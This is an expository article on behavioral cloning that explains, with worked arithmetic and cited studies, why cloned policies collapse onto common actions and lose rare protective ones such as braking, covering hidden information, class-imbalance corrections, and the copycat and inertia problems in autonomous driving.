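# Collapse onto the Most Frequent Human Action in Behavioral Cloning and Its Safety Implications

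## What behavioral cloning learns and what collapse means

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports that people playing the video game Minecraft do nothing (no keypress or mouse movement) in 35% of frames, while early models trained to imitate them often did nothing in more than 95%.

The training method behind those models is behavioral cloning. A person performs a task while a computer records, moment by moment, what the person could observe and what they did. A model then learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation. After training, the model performs the task by taking the actions it predicts. The method goes back at least to work by Pomerleau in 1989, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues cite in their 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They also describe a small drone that flew down a forest trail by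 itself. Researchers had trained it only on images from cameras a hiker wore on the trail, each labeled with the direction the hiker took.

### From recordings to actions

Each recorded run is a demonstration, and the person who gives it is the demonstrator. Training produces a policy: a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into an action or into probabilities over actions. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ after observation $o$. For policies of this kind, training minimizes

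$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. This is the form that Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give, except that they spell out that the observation can include past observations and an instruction. In words: for every recorded frame, look up the probability that the policy gave to what the person actually did, and charge a penalty that grows as that probability falls. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.03 costs about 3.5.

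With enough data and a flexible enough network, the policy with the lowest loss takes each action as often as the demonstrators did in the same situation. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) makes the same point by showing that this loss differs only by a constant from the KL divergence between the human's policy and the robot's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. So the method does not aim at collapse, and an ideal clone of the Minecraft players would take no action about as often as they do.

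Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model further on example responses, is behavioral cloning on text. The observation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. *Controllable AI* (2026) draws this parallel in detail. In both kinds of training, the demonstrator's action always replaces the model's own proposal before the next step, so the model gets no practice handling the results of its own choices.

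Once the model has assigned probabilities to the actions, the program must choose one. It can sample, so that an action with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five, or it can always take the most probable action. The difference is large for rare actions. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (Pearce and Zhu, 2021) describes an agent cloned from human play of a shooting game, with a separate probability for each key and mouse click. Reloading, jumping and firing seldom had a probability above 0.5, so an agent that always took the more probable option would hardly ever have fired its gun. Pearce and Zhu therefore sampled those three actions, but they took the most probable option for walking and aiming because sampling made the movement jerky.

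### Testing on recordings and testing in the world

Offline evaluation runs a policy on recorded observations and compares its actions with the person's. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts and then observes how the world responds. The driving survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that offline evaluation tests a policy in situations the expert reached, while closed-loop evaluation tests it in those it reaches itself.

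In the notation of *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), training minimizes error under $d_E(o)$, the distribution of observations in the demonstrations, but performance depends on $d_{\pi_\theta}(o)$, the distribution that the policy's own actions produce. The difference between these distributions is called covariate shift. For example, a slight steering error puts a car a little to one side of any path a human drove, which makes the policy's next prediction slightly worse, and the car moves further away.

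A rough calculation shows how fast this can grow. Suppose a policy errs with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of a $T$-step run and that, in the worst case, an error at step $t$ spoils all $T - t$ remaining steps. Adding these up gives about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ bad steps, compared with about $\varepsilon T$ for a policy that recovers at once. With one error per thousand steps and runs of a hundred steps, that is about 5 bad steps per run against 0.1. The best-known remedy is DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the policy reaches through its own actions and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes the benefit as errors that grow linearly with time instead of quadratically. Gao and colleagues point out that this assumes, among other things, that the policy can achieve a low loss on the situations it visits.

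In driving research, offline and closed-loop results often disagree. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems. The usual offline measure, the distance between the predicted path and the human's, had no statistically significant relation to the closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36). The system with the smallest offline error had the second-worst driving score. A newer offline score, which checks for collisions and for leaving the road, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight systems, though this is a small sample and several systems still ranked differently on the two scores. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts an existing driving model to closed-loop driving, found the disagreement within a single family of models. Longer offline imitation gave the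 lowest offline error but also added the most closed-loop runs that scored zero for an at-fault failure.

A low offline error is therefore weak evidence that a policy has kept the demonstrator's rarer actions. Some arithmetic shows why.

### A thousand frames of driving

Suppose a log holds 1,000 frames of one person's driving, and in each frame the driver either continued or braked. The counts are invented, but one action is much more common than the other, as in real driving.

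| Situation | Frames | Continue | Brake | Share of frames with braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle visible | 940 | 934 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Obstacle visible | 60 | 36 | 24 | 40% |
| All frames | 1,000 | 970 | 30 | 3% |

The bottom row is the marginal action distribution, which is how often each action occurs over the whole dataset. Each of the two rows above it is a conditional action distribution, which is how often each action occurs given a particular observation. The driver braked in only 40% of the frames with an obstacle because an obstacle usually comes into view well before the driver needs to brake.

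A policy that ignores the situation and brakes at random in 3% of frames would brake about 30 times over the whole log. The driver braked equally often, so comparing overall frequencies would reveal no problem. But only about 2 of the policy's 30 brakes would fall in the 60 frames with an obstacle, where the driver braked 24 times, and the other 28 would fall on open road. This policy still counts as behavioral cloning under the definition in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which requires only that a policy copy the demonstrator's action frequencies given some subset of the available inputs. In its example of a car following another car, the policy has no inputs and copies the marginal distribution of the demonstrator's actions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes the related practical point about robots that a policy can respond to a difference between two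 situations only if its inputs distinguish them.

A policy that continues in every frame fails differently, because it never brakes. Yet it matches the driver in 97% of frames, compared with 94% for the random braker and 96% for a perfect clone that samples from the correct conditional distributions. The perfect clone scores lower because it often brakes in a different frame from the driver. Anyone who chooses among these policies by the share of matching actions will therefore choose the one that never brakes.

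That policy can arise in two ways. The network may have learned only which action is most common, or it may have learned both conditional distributions perfectly but be run by a program that always takes the most probable action. In the second case, the program chooses "continue" both when the road is clear, where its probability is 99.4%, and when it is not, where its probability is 60%. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) describes a related risk in models that predict a future and then an action to fit it: committing to the single most probable future can change how often each action occurs. A network that has learned both distributions is much easier to repair, because it still gives braking a probability of 40% when the road is not clear, and sampling would bring the braking back. Letting the policy observe the distance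 to the obstacle would also help, because most of the 24 braking frames would turn out to be close ones, and "brake" would be the most probable action among close frames.

A policy can pass every check on the log and still fail when it drives. This can happen to the perfect clone that samples if the driver was judging distance, which the log does not record. The driver braked in unbroken runs, and each run held the car back while the obstacle was still in view. The clone also brakes in 40% of the frames with an obstacle, but at scattered moments, so the car hardly slows and soon passes the obstacle or hits it. If this cuts the frames with an obstacle in view from 60 per thousand to 20, the clone brakes about 14 times per thousand frames overall, less than half as often as the driver. Its frequencies within each situation still match the driver's exactly, but its own actions have changed how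 often each situation comes up. *On the Capability Separation* states the general rule that if the demonstrator acted on something the record omits, a clone can match the recorded action frequencies and still fail to reproduce the demonstrated behavior over time.

Frequent-action collapse means that a cloned policy takes a common action more often than the demonstrators did and loses rarer actions that depend on context. The policy that never brakes is the extreme case, and the one that brakes in scattered taps is a milder case that appears only in closed loop. The policy that brakes at random ignores context, but it has a related failure rather than collapse because it still brakes as often overall as the demonstrators did. In Minecraft, the model did nothing in 95% of frames, compared with 35% for the players, so copying the players' overall frequencies can't explain its behavior.

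Ordinary compounding error does not favor any common action. A car can drift out of its lane through small steering errors, some to the left and some to the right. In language models, mode collapse is a loss of variety among good answers, so repeated sampling gives nearly the same answer. The policy that never brakes has instead lost the one action the situation required.

### Why the rare actions matter

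The driver avoids collisions mostly by braking, which takes up only 30 frames, or 3% of the log. Braking is a protective action, meaning one that people take rarely and that prevents harm. Other protective actions include pausing, asking, refusing and handing over to someone else. They are rare because on most days nothing is about to go wrong, so an accurate record of competent people mostly shows them carrying on. Parekh and colleagues note that driving datasets contain mostly everyday road conditions and very few scenes with, for example, a jaywalking or hidden pedestrian. They describe the same imbalance for robot arms, where a human may spend most of a demonstration reaching a goal and only a few frames steering around an obstacle.

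Some rare actions are mistakes, and dropping those improves the policy. But a mistake and an emergency stop can be equally rare, so frequency alone is not enough to distinguish them. For example, a driver who brakes for no reason in 6 frames adds the same count to the bottom row as one who brakes for a child in 6 frames.

The loss is hard to see in average scores, as it is in the log, because so few frames matter. Policies score lower on tests that pick out dangerous moments. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop test on 28 kinds of safety-critical events in which the best of 20 learned driving policies succeeded in 62% of cases, while a planner with hand-written rules succeeded in 81%. Such events are harder than everyday driving, and the figures do not separate failures caused by missing braking behavior from those caused by poor perception or bad planning. *Lao Siji* provides more direct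 evidence about braking because it classifies its collisions. Across three training runs, its final policy still had 44 at-fault front collisions. In left turns the car mostly hit crossing or oncoming traffic, and in right turns it mostly hit stationary vehicles.

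## How the training objective treats rare actions

A few lines of algebra show why log loss does not itself favor common actions. Take a single situation in which the driver brakes with probability $p$, and let the policy brake with probability $q$. The average loss there is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

Its slope in $q$ is $-p/q+(1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q=p$. If the policy brakes less often than the driver, lowering the loss means raising $q$, however rare braking is. With any number of actions, the average loss splits into two parts:

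$$-\sum_a p(a\mid o)\log \pi(a\mid o)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi).$$

The expected cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the human driver's choices plus the KL divergence between the driver's action distribution, $p(a\mid o)$, and the policy. No policy can change the entropy, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when the policy equals $p(a\mid o)$. Sampling from that policy keeps rare actions at the human rate.

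*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, with enough demonstrations, the distribution of whole runs a clone produces when it acts on its own approaches the expert's, even when the expert acts partly at random. The proof assumes that some setting of the network reproduces the expert exactly, which means the expert used no information the network lacks.

A clone that brakes too rarely therefore has some other problem. It may lack information the driver had, the program may not sample its actions from the policy, or training may have stopped well short of the best policy.

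### When the driver knew more than the model

Suppose the driver acted on the observation $o$ and on something else, $z$, that the recording omits. The policy with the lowest loss is then

$$\pi^*(a\mid o)=\sum_z p(z\mid o)\,p(a\mid o,z),$$

the driver's behavior averaged over everything $z$ might have been. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove this and name it policy averaging.

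*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driving dataset that is purely visual, so the model never receives the car horns that the driver heard. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a horn sounds in 5% of a set of visually identical frames, and the driver brakes in 90% of the frames with a horn and 2% of the others. The model can do no better than to brake with probability $0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.02$, or 6.4%, in every frame. The policy gets closer to the marginal distribution of the driver's actions as the recording omits more of the driver's reasons.

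After averaging, a policy that samples its actions still brakes in 6.4% of these frames, as the driver did, but at the wrong moments. If the program instead takes the most probable action, the policy collapses and never brakes, because braking has a probability of only 6.4% in every frame. If the policy had received the horn as an input, braking would have had a probability of 90% when the horn sounded, and the program would have chosen it.

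Weihs and colleagues show how badly the averaged policy can perform even when the program samples its actions. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. Its teacher knows which end, but the agent can see only a short distance. A sensible agent would walk to one end and turn back if the goal was not there. The clone instead steps left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. If the corridor extends ten steps each way and the agent can see one step ahead, this random walk takes 81 steps on average to bring an end into view, while a straight walk takes nine.

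Another example has several doors. One always gives 1 point, but opens only with a code that takes trial and error to find. The others need no code; one of them gives 2 points, and each of the rest loses 2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and always opens it. The clone doesn't know which door that is, so it picks at random among the doors without a code. With four doors in all, it loses two thirds of a point on average. Working out the code would have been the careful choice, but the demonstrations never show this because the teacher didn't need to do it. Similarly, a teacher who already knows the answer has no reason to demonstrate asking for it.

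More recordings of the same kind can't close this gap. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, show that the lowest achievable imitation loss stays above zero whenever the teacher acts differently in two situations that look the same to the student. They address this by training the teacher to act only on information that the student's observations also contain, which works when the teacher is a program. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) studies the same idea in robot manipulation and video games, and finds that what the expert knew during the demonstrations affects how well a clone performs on new tasks.

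If the hidden fact leaves traces in the history of a run, a learner that receives that history may be able to work out what the expert knew. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) finds that methods that train on the learner's own runs can use this history, while methods that train only on recordings struggle to. Some hidden facts do no harm, and *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact test for whether imitation is possible despite hidden facts, but applying it requires a diagram of what causes what in the task.

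### Taking the most probable action

Now suppose the network has enough information to estimate the probabilities correctly. The driver brakes in 3% of frames, so the odds of braking are 3 to 97. If a cue, such as brake lights ahead, is ten times as likely to appear in frames where the driver brakes as in other frames, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten, to 30 to 97, which is a probability of about 24%. A program that takes the most probable action still doesn't brake. It would brake only if the cue were more than 97/3, or about 32, times as likely to appear in braking frames.

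Whether 24% is enough to justify braking depends on how harmful a missed brake is compared with a needless one, and the log loss doesn't account for that difference. If a missed brake is 100 times as harmful, braking has the lower expected harm whenever $100p>1-p$, or when $p$ is above about 1%.

To compare the possible rules, let the cue appear in 90% of the frames where the driver braked and 9% of the others. These are the results over 1,000 frames, counting each needless brake as 1 and each missed brake as 100:

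| Rule | Missed brakes | Needless brakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most probable action | 30 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Sample from the probabilities | 24 | 24 | about 2,400 |
| Brake in every frame | 0 | 970 | 970 |
| Brake when the probability is above 1% | 3 | 87 | about 390 |

Sampling makes the program brake as often as the driver, but mostly in the wrong frames, because it picks at random among the 114 frames with the cue and has no way to distinguish the 27 where braking matters. Matching the human braking rate is therefore a weak safety standard when the model's information is poor.

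The third row is a reason to treat the penalties with caution, since a car that never moves gets a lower penalty than one that brakes at the human rate. Scoring each frame separately ignores what happens when a car stops in traffic and stays there. The calculation also assumes that braking was necessary whenever the driver braked, but drivers are sometimes wrong.

### How little the loss rewards learning when to brake

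A policy that predicts a 3% chance of braking in every frame has an average loss of

$$-0.03\ln 0.03-0.97\ln 0.97\approx 0.135$$

nats per frame (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). A policy that knew exactly when the driver would brake would have a loss of zero. One that gave each action a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.693. Learning how common braking is therefore removes 0.558 nats, and everything there is to learn about when to brake is worth at most another 0.135. In the earlier log of 1,000 frames, learning that a visible obstacle matters is worth only 0.058. Judged by accuracy, there seems to be even less left to learn, because "always continue" is already right 97% of the time.

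Parekh and colleagues bound how far a policy can diverge from the human in rare situations. If $L$ is the average divergence over the whole dataset, and one kind of situation makes up a share $\rho$ of it, the average divergence in those situations can be as large as $L/\rho$. Frames with an obstacle made up 6% of the log. In the worst case, where all the error falls on these frames, a policy with an overall divergence of 0.01 nats could brake in only 16% of them, while the driver braked in 40%.

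Parekh and colleagues also tested the effect on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. They kept the total at 63 demonstrations but cut one region's share from 21 to 9. Success in that region fell significantly, whichever region it was. The same happened when the arm had to open a drawer or move a slider and one of the two tasks had 10 demonstrations instead of 15. These drops could have come from the smaller share or from having fewer examples. But success improved when they gave each behavior equal weight in training, so the smaller share caused at least part of the drop.

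Limited capacity makes the problem worse. Parekh and colleagues analyze a policy with a single adjustable number that has to serve every behavior. Under their assumptions, the best value is the average of the values each behavior needs, weighted by how common each behavior is. If 90% of the data call for +1 and 10% for −1, the best value is 0.8, which is far from the −1 that the rare behavior needs. A policy flexible enough to treat the situations separately doesn't have to average across them. But Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022) point out in *ABC* that a policy that outputs a single bell curve still averages different good actions within one situation.

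### Networks learn the frequencies first

Large networks usually have the capacity, but they don't learn everything at once. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks first learn to predict the overall label frequencies for every input. A network trained on the driving log would first predict a 3% chance of braking, whatever is on the road. The paper proves this for simplified networks in which each layer only multiplies and adds, and reports the same phase in convolutional networks, which are often used for images. The simplified networks learn a pattern faster the more strongly it runs through the data, and the strongest pattern is what all the examples have in common. People who learned the same categories over three days also showed signs of this phase.

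Performance on rare classes can get worse before it improves. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, trained a network on two classes in a ratio of 60 to 1. Almost at once, it labeled every example as the common class. Each training step follows the sum of the two classes' gradients, the directions that would reduce each class's loss, and early on the common class's gradient is larger roughly in proportion to the imbalance. At 60 to 1, a step is sure to reduce the rare class's loss only if the two directions are less than about 91 degrees apart. At wider angles, training can raise the rare class's loss until the common class's loss is small.

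Training on small random batches adds noise to the gradient. When braking occurs in 3% of frames, 38% of batches of 32 frames contain no braking, and most of the others contain only one or two examples. Francazi and colleagues show that this makes the direction of the rare class's gradient noisier, so equalizing the size of the two classes' gradients is not enough unless the batches are large.

The effect varies by dataset. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that accuracy on the rare class mostly fell to 0% early in training and then rose, but that imbalance did little harm in a few datasets. It links these exceptions to classes that are easy to separate, which may include a pedestrian directly in front of the car but probably not one half hidden behind a van.

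The delay matters most if training stops early. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on data in which about 3% of examples were from the minority class. Overall accuracy exceeded 99% after 100 passes through the data, but accuracy on the minority class took 140 passes to reach that level. Stopping at 100 would have produced a model with high overall accuracy that had not finished learning the minority class.

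### Correcting for imbalance

One of the two main remedies for imbalanced classes is to adjust the network's output after training. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes logit adjustment, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's training frequency from the network's score for that class. This is the same as dividing each class's probability by its frequency and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the example with the cue, where braking has a frequency of 3%, the adjustment raises its probability from 24% to 91%.

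With logit adjustment, the program brakes whenever the original probability of braking is above 3%, the overall rate of braking. That is the right threshold if a missed brake is about 32 times as bad as a needless one. The adjustment therefore implies how bad each error is, but it bases this on how rare the action is, and rarity is a poor guide to harm. Sounding the horn, for example, may be rarer than braking but no more important.

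*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that the adjustment also requires the unadjusted model to be calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a 20% probability happen 20% of the time. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes the further assumption that each class looks the same in use as in training. That assumption is less likely to hold for a cloned driver, because its own errors lead to emergencies that look different from the ones human drivers got into.

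The other remedy is to change the training, either by showing the rare class more often or by giving it more weight in the loss. If each braking frame counts $w$ times, the policy with the lowest loss has

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=w\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The weight multiplies the odds of braking in every situation. With $w=32$, braking and continuing have equal total weight, which gives the same 91% as logit adjustment. But a program that samples from this policy would brake in about 19% of all frames, roughly six times as often as the driver, because the odds also rise when nothing is wrong.

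Medical risk models provide the best evidence on this distortion. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without balancing the classes. Balancing did not improve the models' ability to rank patients by risk, and it made the predicted risks less accurate. They note that moving the decision threshold on a well-calibrated model often detects just as many additional cases. Researchers have seldom checked whether balancing harms calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed a popular method that balances data by generating artificial rare examples, and found that none of the 71 empirical studies it examined reported a measure of calibration.

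It is less clear how far the damage can be undone. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) discarded common examples from a dataset with a 70-to-1 imbalance, and the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies rose from 0.008 to 0.395. A single recalibration step after training repaired it. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, summarized by Andersen and colleagues, recalibration was not always enough. When only the class ratio has changed, the formula above can also be applied in reverse. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) applied a correction of this kind to decision trees trained on balanced data and cut their error rate by an average of 10.6% across 26 datasets.

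Reweighting is largely pointless for a model that has already learned the right probabilities, because adjusting the decision threshold has the same effect. But a neural network partway through training has not learned them yet, and giving rare examples more weight can change what it learns next. This may be why balancing helped the robot arm but not the clinical models, most of which work from short tables of measurements.

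Correcting for class imbalance can raise accuracy on rare classes while lowering it on common ones. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compared corrections on a set of 100 image classes in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Logit adjustment alone gave 62.4% accuracy on the common classes and 26.1% on the rare ones. Adding balanced sampling raised accuracy on the rare classes to 31.4% but lowered it on the common ones to 48.7%. Parekh and colleagues add that weighting actions equally does not make them equally likely to succeed, since throwing a ball at a moving target needs more precision than dropping it into a large bin.

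### What more data and larger models can cure

More data fixes errors that come only from having too few examples, but it does so slowly. The simplest kind of clone is a table with one row per situation. Minimizing log loss makes each row match the action frequencies recorded for that situation, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that these approach the expert's true frequencies very slowly. Suppose a driver brakes in one of every thousand visits to some situation and the log holds 500 visits. There is a 61% chance that the log contains no braking in that situation, in which case the clone would never brake there.

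The guarantee that Foster and colleagues prove also allows rare behaviors to disappear. It bounds the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between the clone's runs and the expert's, by $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 demonstrations, a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 0.0034. The clone could then entirely lose a behavior that occurs in fewer than about one in 300 of the expert's runs and still satisfy the bound. Ten times as many demonstrations would lower that threshold to about one run in 3,000.

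No dataset covers every situation, so a clone's behavior in unfamiliar ones also matters. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) explains that a tabular policy gives every action the same probability in a situation it has no record of. Neural networks tend to behave differently. Rubruck and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues in which networks given unfamiliar inputs fell back on the overall label frequencies. A driving policy that did this would give "continue" a 97% probability on a road unlike any in its training data, where a careful person would slow down.

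Larger models appear to learn rare classes with less delay. Bachoc and colleagues cut one of ten image classes from 5,000 examples to 50 and measured how much longer the network took to reach 90% training accuracy on that class than on the data as a whole. It took 450% longer for a network with about half a million parameters and 145% longer for one with 42 million. The networks also differed in design, so size may not explain the whole difference, and training accuracy could partly reflect memorization. Still, longer training and larger models are reasonable remedies when a network is slow to learn rare classes.

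Neither supplies information that the recording omits. A million more hours of silent video would only make the 6.4% estimate more precise, whereas adding a microphone could raise that estimate to 90% when a horn sounds. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that more data, memory and computation will not solve every decision problem.

A larger model can indirectly improve the choice of action if it picks up a useful cue in the video that smaller models miss, such as the distance to the car ahead. But where the true probability of braking is 24%, even a perfect model will predict 24%, and the program will continue without braking unless someone has designed it to account for the harm of failing to brake.

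## Copying the previous action in driving

In a recording of someone driving, the driver's previous action often predicts the next one better than anything on the road does. People hold a pedal for seconds at a time and a camera takes many frames per second, so consecutive actions are nearly always the same.

Suppose the 30 braking frames in the earlier 1,000-frame log came in five unbroken runs of six. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only on the first frame of each run and the first frame after it. With ten errors, it matches the driver in 99% of frames, compared with 97% for the policy that never brakes. Knowing the previous action lowers the log loss by about 0.090 nats per frame, while knowing whether an obstacle is visible lowers it by 0.058, so training rewards copying more than detecting obstacles.

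When the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so there are no human changes for it to copy. In the log, braking follows a frame of "continue" about 0.5% of the time, so a policy that always takes the most probable action never starts to brake. A policy that samples from the probabilities would brake about as often as the driver, and for about as long each time, but regardless of what is happening on the road. Many driving networks cannot sample because they output a single value for the pedals instead of probabilities.

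A driving policy can infer much of the previous action from a speed reading or two successive images, even if that action isn't an explicit input. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named the tendency to copy the previous action the copycat problem. They argue that it arises when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from what it observes. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, illustrate the danger with a pedestrian who steps into the road. The human driver brakes at once, but the copying policy brakes late or not at all.

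### More input and worse driving

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two driving models. The first receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both models reach a low training loss, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. On the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so this model doesn't start braking when it should. The second model has learned to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

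This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also tested the effect in practice. They took tasks that cloned policies could learn, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong, and added the previous action to the input, which in Pong meant printing a symbol in a corner of the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the extra cue approached the expert's score, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy with the cue played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

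Dequan Wang and colleagues compared driving policies in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's recent positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but it drove about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely. Researchers had reported similar trouble with early driving networks in the 2000s.

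To address this, De Haan and colleagues train one network that works with any subset of its inputs switched off, then find which inputs to switch off. This requires either an expert to answer questions about selected situations or trial runs in which each candidate drives and is scored. The method worked on small problems, but the number of subsets doubles with each added input.

### Cars that stay stopped

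Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a form of the problem that occurs even without history. They built a test called NoCrash in the driving simulator CARLA, with three conditions: empty roads, regular traffic and dense traffic. The car must reach its destination within a time limit, and any significant collision ends the attempt as a failure. A scripted driver with full knowledge of the simulated scene provided the demonstrations, so careless human driving can't explain the results.

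The cloned policies received one camera image, the car's speed and a route command. Cars that had stopped, for example at a red light, often failed to start again, which is known as the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stayed stationary in the next frame, so the network learned to associate zero speed with no throttle. This can happen even if standing still isn't the most common action overall, as long as it is by far the most common action at zero speed.

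Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and in most conditions the best results came from 10 hours. The share of attempts that failed through inertia rose with the amount of data. They attribute this to extra hours mostly repeating the same few behaviors, so that variety grows too slowly. That is plausible, but it may depend on the setting, since all the data came from one simulated town with 2.9 km of road. The mix of behaviors may also have been similar in every hour. If so, the extra data did not strengthen the association itself and may just have let the network fit it more closely.

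The random seed used in training also affected how policies failed. Of two policies that differed only in their seed, one hit other vehicles more often, and the other ran out of time more often because it kept stopping unnecessarily.

Codevilla and colleagues partly remedied this by training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image. This pushes the image-processing part of the network to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space ahead or a traffic light. Some cars still got stuck, but success in a new town with new weather rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It barely changed in regular traffic (54% to 56%).

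Making the policy apply more throttle instead would help the car start moving, but Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) warn in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* that it also makes the car hit other cars more often. They therefore compare methods by the sum of their inertia failure and collision rates. Their system uses a statistical test to select the features that help predict the driver's future speed, and sets the car's speed from those alone. They report that it cut inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%.

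### Making copying harder

Wen and colleagues first measured how much cloned policies repeat themselves. For six simulated robots, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. Its squared error was 3 to 38 times lower on the cloned policies' actions than on the expert's. The clones exaggerated the expert's steadiness, and those that exaggerated it most tended to perform worst.

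The same 2020 paper proposes a remedy that trains two networks against each other. The first compresses recent observations into a summary from which the policy chooses its action. The second, an adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from that summary, and the first network is penalized when the adversary succeeds. The correct current action is usually the same as the previous one, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. The adversary therefore also receives the current action, so that the penalty applies only to information about the previous action that the current one doesn't already provide.

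The full method raised a walking robot's score from 592 to 1,296, while the expert scored 2,428. On a hopping robot, the adversary alone raised the score from 293 to 683, even though this policy's squared error in predicting the expert's recorded actions was about ten times larger. These robots received joint positions rather than images, and Wen and colleagues report no significant gain yet on images.

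A year later, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, took a simpler approach that does work with images. They reason that training will favor copying whenever

$$\varepsilon_{\text{change}} < \text{error of the best-driving policy on the recordings},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{change}}$ is the share of frames in which the demonstrator's action changes unpredictably, and each such frame costs the copier an error of 1. In the log of 1,000 frames, that share is 1%. A policy that brakes for the right reasons, but starts and stops each run two frames earlier or later than the driver, makes 20 errors to the copier's ten. The loss therefore prefers the copier, although the other policy is a much better driver.

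They give extra weight to the frames where the action changes. To find these frames, they first train a small network to predict each action from earlier actions alone, then select the frames where its error is largest. They tested this on NoCrash in dense traffic, where all the policies already included the speed-prediction remedy.

| Training method | Success with speed as an input | Success without it |
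|---|---|---|
| One image | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Several past images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Past images, extra weight on changes | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| Past images, extra weight on rare actions | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| Past images, DAgger with 120,000 expert labels | 35.2% | 28.3% |

When the policy was given the car's speed, adding past images made driving worse, and weighting the changes only brought success back to the level of a single image. When it was not given the speed, past images helped because a single image does not show how fast the car is moving, and weighting the changes raised success by another 11 percentage points. The method did better than DAgger, although it needed no new expert labels.

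The fourth row shows a standard correction for imbalanced classes, which performed worse than no correction. This is probably because each run of braking contains many braking frames, but the driver reacts to something new in only one of them. Copying the previous action gives the right answer in nearly all of these frames, so giving them all extra weight also rewards a model for copying.

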